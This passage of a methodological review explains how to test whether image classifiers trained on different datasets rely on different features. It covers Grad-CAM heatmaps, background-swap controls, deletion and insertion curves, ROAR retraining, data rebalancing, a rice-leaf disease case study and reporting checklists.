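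To check whether pasting alone affects a classifier, Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph. Li left out any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs. The check only measures the net change, so a classifier that lost 30 correct answers and gained 30 others would pass. With all 20 classifiers included, the result was almost the same, a fall of 6.5 points.

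With the hardest pairing, classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet collection lost 7.2 points, and those with further training data lost 4.6. More training data may make classifiers depend less on the background, but the second group had only five classifiers. Classifiers that were weaker on ImageNet also tended to lose more, so accuracy could explain part of the difference.

Two recent papers refine the control. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that contain the same object in the same position, so differences between objects cancel out. It also repeats the measurement with the natural background removed, to check that the result doesn't depend on one particular replacement. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, defines reliance on a cue as

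$$\text{error after a misleading edit} - \text{error after a matched control edit}.$$

One of its misleading edits pastes in a word naming an absent object, and the control pastes in a word naming an object in the picture. The same definition works for image classifiers when the edits involve watermarks, captions or backgrounds.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests how the heatmap ranks all the pixels in an image. A program replaces the most highlighted pixels with a fill, then the next most highlighted, and so on, recording the probability of the class at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a large area is better.

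*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies both the deletion and insertion tests to 200 images, using a blurred copy of each image to replace missing pixels. Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.605. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, the insertion areas for Grad-CAM and a variant were 0.932 and 0.925, but random order reached 0.902. Leaves dominate those images, so restoring almost any pixels soon recovers the prediction. A high insertion score is therefore hard to interpret without the random-order score for comparison.

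Deleting random pixels is a weak control for Grad-CAM because it leaves small holes that a network can compensate for using the surrounding pixels, while deleting the pixels ranked highest by a Grad-CAM heatmap removes a connected area. A stronger control deletes pixels in the order given by the same model's heatmap for a different image. That heatmap is similarly smooth but does not match the content of the image being tested.

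The fill brightness used to replace a pixel can reverse the result. Suppose a class score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.1$ are the brightnesses of two pixels. Replacing each pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Replacing each with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.4 for the first but *raises* it by 0.8 for the second. The second pixel therefore counts for the class when the fill is black and against it when the fill is grey.

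Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for linear models the best heatmap method under deletion depends on the fill. When they tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, the ranking under deletion changed considerably with the fill. The ranking under insertion was steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were very unlike natural ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, also reports that changing the fill swapped the two best methods, one of which was Grad-CAM.

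Fills pose an extra problem when the models were trained on different datasets. If one dataset has many product photographs on white and the other has only street scenes, white patches will be more common in the first model's training images than in the second's. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill for each network that leaves the features in its penultimate layer at zero. This works for studying one network, but in a comparison the two models would be tested on different images.

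Comparing separate deletion curves for two models is less informative than deleting *both* models' highlighted regions and running both models on each version. Suppose model A's heatmaps highlight wheels and model B's highlight the road. With invented numbers, the drop in the probability of "car" might be:

| Deleted region | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Road | 0.10 | 0.35 |

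Deleting the wheels lowers A's score by 0.20 more than deleting the road does, and lowers B's by 0.20 less, so the contrast between the models is 0.40. If any hole in an image lowered B's score by an extra 0.10, both of B's drops would grow by 0.10 and the contrast would stay the same. The two regions should have similar areas and shapes, because a larger hole usually lowers the score more.

### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

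*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes retraining to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. Its method, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the most highlighted pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains new networks on the edited images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the new networks couldn't find elsewhere.

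In one experiment on the effect of retraining, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the edited images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop was due to the images' strange appearance rather than missing information.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a later ROAR test on CIFAR-10, in which Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps brought its results close to Grad-CAM's, which suggests that ROAR gives smoother maps better scores.

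*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that networks retrained on bird photographs were 71.0% accurate after losing half the pixels at random, but only 28.2% accurate after losing half the image as one random rectangle, although neither kind of removal uses any information about a model. Blurring heatmaps, which also adds no information about the model, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The effect on Grad-CAM was inconclusive, probably because its heatmaps are already smooth. ROAD had the same weakness, with blurring improving its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

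A dataset whose models have smoother heatmaps could get better ROAR scores even if those heatmaps are no more faithful. ROAR also evaluates networks retrained on the altered images, not the original classifier. If removing the water from duck photographs leaves accuracy unchanged after retraining, the original classifier may still have relied on the water, since the new networks could have learned to use the duck instead. A fall in accuracy isn't conclusive either, because the removed area may contain information that the new networks would have used but the original classifier ignored. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the label, as a grey patch shaped like an aeroplane would.

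ROAR is most useful for questions about the data, such as whether the backgrounds in dataset B contain information that the objects don't. But it takes a lot of compute. With five networks at each of five removal levels, comparing two datasets requires training 50 networks.

### Rebalancing the training data

To test whether a property of the training data caused a difference in heatmaps, a researcher can change that property and retrain the network, as in the doctor and nurse experiment. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, a dataset in which the background is unrelated to the class. It was 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, barely above chance. Compared with a network trained on the original photographs, it was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand test images but less accurate on original photographs. Its saliency maps for two example images also highlighted more of the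 object.

The accuracy on backgrounds alone is good evidence that the network stopped using them. The gain of 17.3 points is weaker evidence, because the Mixed-Rand network was also the only one trained on cut-and-pasted objects. A network trained on Mixed-Same would control for this, since its training images would be edited the same way but have fitting backgrounds.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the approach, adding images with swapped backgrounds during training. The method assumes that the object alone determines the class, so it would be a poor choice for categories such as deserts.

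Other kinds of rebalancing require knowing the shortcut in advance. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls this impractical for realistic problems, which may have many shortcuts. When the shortcut is known, rebalancing is hard to beat. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) combined it with several methods that try to separate a shortcut from the useful features, and only one combination did more than slightly better than rebalancing alone. The paper tests each classifier on data where the correlation is unchanged, removed or reversed. The reversed data are the most informative, because a classifier that still uses the shortcut will do very badly on them.

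If rebalancing has no effect, the suspected property may still have mattered. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained networks to predict whether the sum of a list of integers was odd or even, a task where they could use the largest integer as a shortcut. Increasing the share of training examples where the shortcut worked from 50% to 90% made sufficiently large networks *more* likely to learn the correct rule. The paper suggests that the network soon fits the examples the shortcut can solve, so they stop influencing training. Image classifiers may not behave the same way, but the experiment is a reason to measure reliance on the suspected property after rebalancing instead of assuming that it fell.

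### A study of rice leaves

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) combined an intervention with Grad-CAM to find out why classifiers fail on new datasets. The study used 5,419 images from three datasets and trained ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 with three random seeds. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

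| Dataset | Setting | Macro-F1 within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RiceLeafBD | Studio, white background | 0.901 |
| Dhan-Shomadhan | Field | 0.618 |
| BRRI | Field | 0.638 |

The average was 0.719 within datasets and 0.436 across them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests across datasets included only the two or three classes that each pair of datasets shared. Guessing with balanced classes would give about 0.50 for two classes and 0.33 for three, or an average of 0.44 over the six pairs. The classifiers therefore did about as well as guessing on unfamiliar datasets, which is worse than the fall from 0.719 suggests.

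To test the role of the background, Paul blacked out everything except the leaf and retrained the networks on the masked images. Retraining avoids the mismatch between ordinary training images and edited test images. Paul segmented the leaves with two methods, MobileSAM (a general-purpose segmentation network) and a colour threshold.

| Masking method | Average change in macro-F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
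| MobileSAM, first seed | +0.080 | 0.081 |
| MobileSAM, second seed | +0.053 | 0.417 |
| MobileSAM, both seeds (n = 36) | +0.066 | 0.062 |
| Colour threshold, first seed | +0.040 | 0.325 |

The changes are all in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.062 would normally mean, because the test assumes independent observations and these aren't. The 36 observations are 18 combinations of model and dataset pair, each measured with two seeds, and all of them come from the same three datasets. Masking can also introduce new differences, since a leaf on a white studio background is easier to cut out than one in a field. Paul acknowledges that segmentation errors could affect the result.

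Paul's main positive finding is that stronger data augmentation raised macro-F1 by 0.070, with gains in 15 of 18 cases. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its test statistic of 120 would give a p-value of about 0.14 for 18 pairs, so one of the figures must be wrong. A classifier built on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, also did badly across datasets, scoring 0.451, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the only cause of the problem.

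Paul then drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for 12 predictions on unfamiliar datasets, six correct and six incorrect. If the errors came from relying on the background, heatmaps for incorrect predictions should be brighter near the edges. Paul measured the average brightness within 15% of the image's edges, relative to a uniform heatmap, which scores 1. The average was 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for incorrect ones (p = 0.462). Paul concludes that Grad-CAM cannot reliably diagnose a change of dataset from fewer than 20 images.

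Twelve images are too few to settle that. The reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.46 for the difference between the groups, so even the direction is uncertain. Detecting a true difference of this size would take roughly 90 predictions per group, which would be easy because Grad-CAM heatmaps take little compute.

The measure is also poor. A 15% margin on every side leaves a central area of 70% × 70%, so the "border" covers 51% of the image. A long rice leaf can extend into it, and the centre can contain background. Paul already had leaf masks and could have measured the share of each heatmap on the leaf. Comparing correct with incorrect predictions is also a problem when classifiers do about as well as guessing, because many correct answers are lucky and their heatmaps may be no better placed than those for errors.

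### A complete comparison with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether two collections of vehicle photographs, A and B, lead classifiers to attend to different things. She trains five ResNet-50 networks on each collection. Every network has a different seed, but all are trained on the same classes and the same number of images. Her test set has 500 held-out photographs of cars from each collection, each with an object mask.

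For every model and photograph, she computes a heatmap for "car" from the last feature maps, using the score before the softmax. She keeps the top 10 of the 49 cells, about 20% of the image, which gives a chance IoU of 0.11.

| Measure | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Average IoU between models trained on the same collection | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Average IoU between A models and B models | 0.55 | 0.55 |
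| Share of the heatmap on the car | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The average IoU within collections is 0.60, so changing the collection lowers it by 0.05. If the real split of the ten models has the largest difference of all 126 splits, the permutation test gives its minimum p-value, 0.008.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. After subtracting the chance level of 0.11 from both scores, agreement between models trained on different collections is (0.55 − 0.11)/(0.60 − 0.11), or 90%, of the agreement between models trained on the same one. The share of the heatmap on the car differs more clearly. If every A model has a higher share than every B model, the permutation test again gives a p-value of 0.008. She now has a specific hypothesis that B models rely more on the background.

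To test the finding, the researcher pastes each car onto a background from another car photograph as a control, then onto a background from a photograph of a different class. She measures the effect of the swap as the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. She runs all ten models on the same edited images.

| Possible result | Cost for A models | Cost for B models |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reliance on backgrounds | 4 points | 5 points |
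| Greater reliance by B models | 4 points | 19 points |

If the accuracy drops are 4 and 5 points, the heatmaps differ without a matching difference in reliance on the road. With a standard deviation of 2 points between models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 4 points, so she can rule out a large difference but not a small one. B models may respond to the edge of a car in neighbouring heatmap cells that mostly cover road, or they may use the road but still classify well without it. In their noise tests, Moayeri and colleagues found the reverse, a difference in reliance without a matching difference in heatmaps.

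Suppose changing the backgrounds lowers accuracy by 4 points for models trained on A and 19 points for models trained on B, with an interval of about 12 to 18 points for the difference. This result agrees with the heatmaps, so the researcher can reasonably say that B models rely more on backgrounds. To find out why, she could train five more networks on B with backgrounds shuffled between classes, and five with backgrounds shuffled only within classes. If the drop shrinks from 19 to 6 points only when backgrounds are shuffled between classes, the pairing of vehicles with backgrounds in B caused most of the reliance. If accuracy on a third collection also rises only for those networks, the reliance probably explains part of the B models' failure to generalise.

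### What to report

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies of AI for microscope slides. They found that only a few tested together whether the highlighted regions affect the prediction, whether the model has learned clinical concepts, and whether explanations hold up at other hospitals. Their recommendations apply to most comparisons of classifiers:

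- Test a highlighted region with an intervention before claiming that it drives the prediction.
- Use realistic edits, such as blurring or filling a gap with neighbouring tissue, and avoid black or solid-colour patches.
- Report at least one gradient-based method and one method that alters the image, and describe where they disagree.
- Check whether explanations stay consistent across institutions and scanners.

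Realistic edits involve a compromise, since a light blur may leave enough evidence for the classifier to use. Agreement between heatmap methods only partly supports a finding, because the methods can make the same error. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, for example, both highlighted an animal the network couldn't see. There are also calls for standard reporting templates like those for clinical prediction models.

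A report comparing classifiers trained on different datasets should state:

- the architecture, starting weights, number of models per dataset and accuracy of every model on every test set
- where the test images came from, how the researcher selected them, and how many each model misclassified
- the layer, class and score used for the heatmaps, the rule for making masks, and the number of empty heatmaps
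- the similarity within and between datasets, the chance level, and a test that treats each model as one observation
- how the researcher edited the images, with examples, and the results of the control edit
- the effect of each intervention for every model and class, including interventions that found no difference
- whether the evidence supports a difference in heatmaps, a difference in what the models use, or an explanation of why one of them fails
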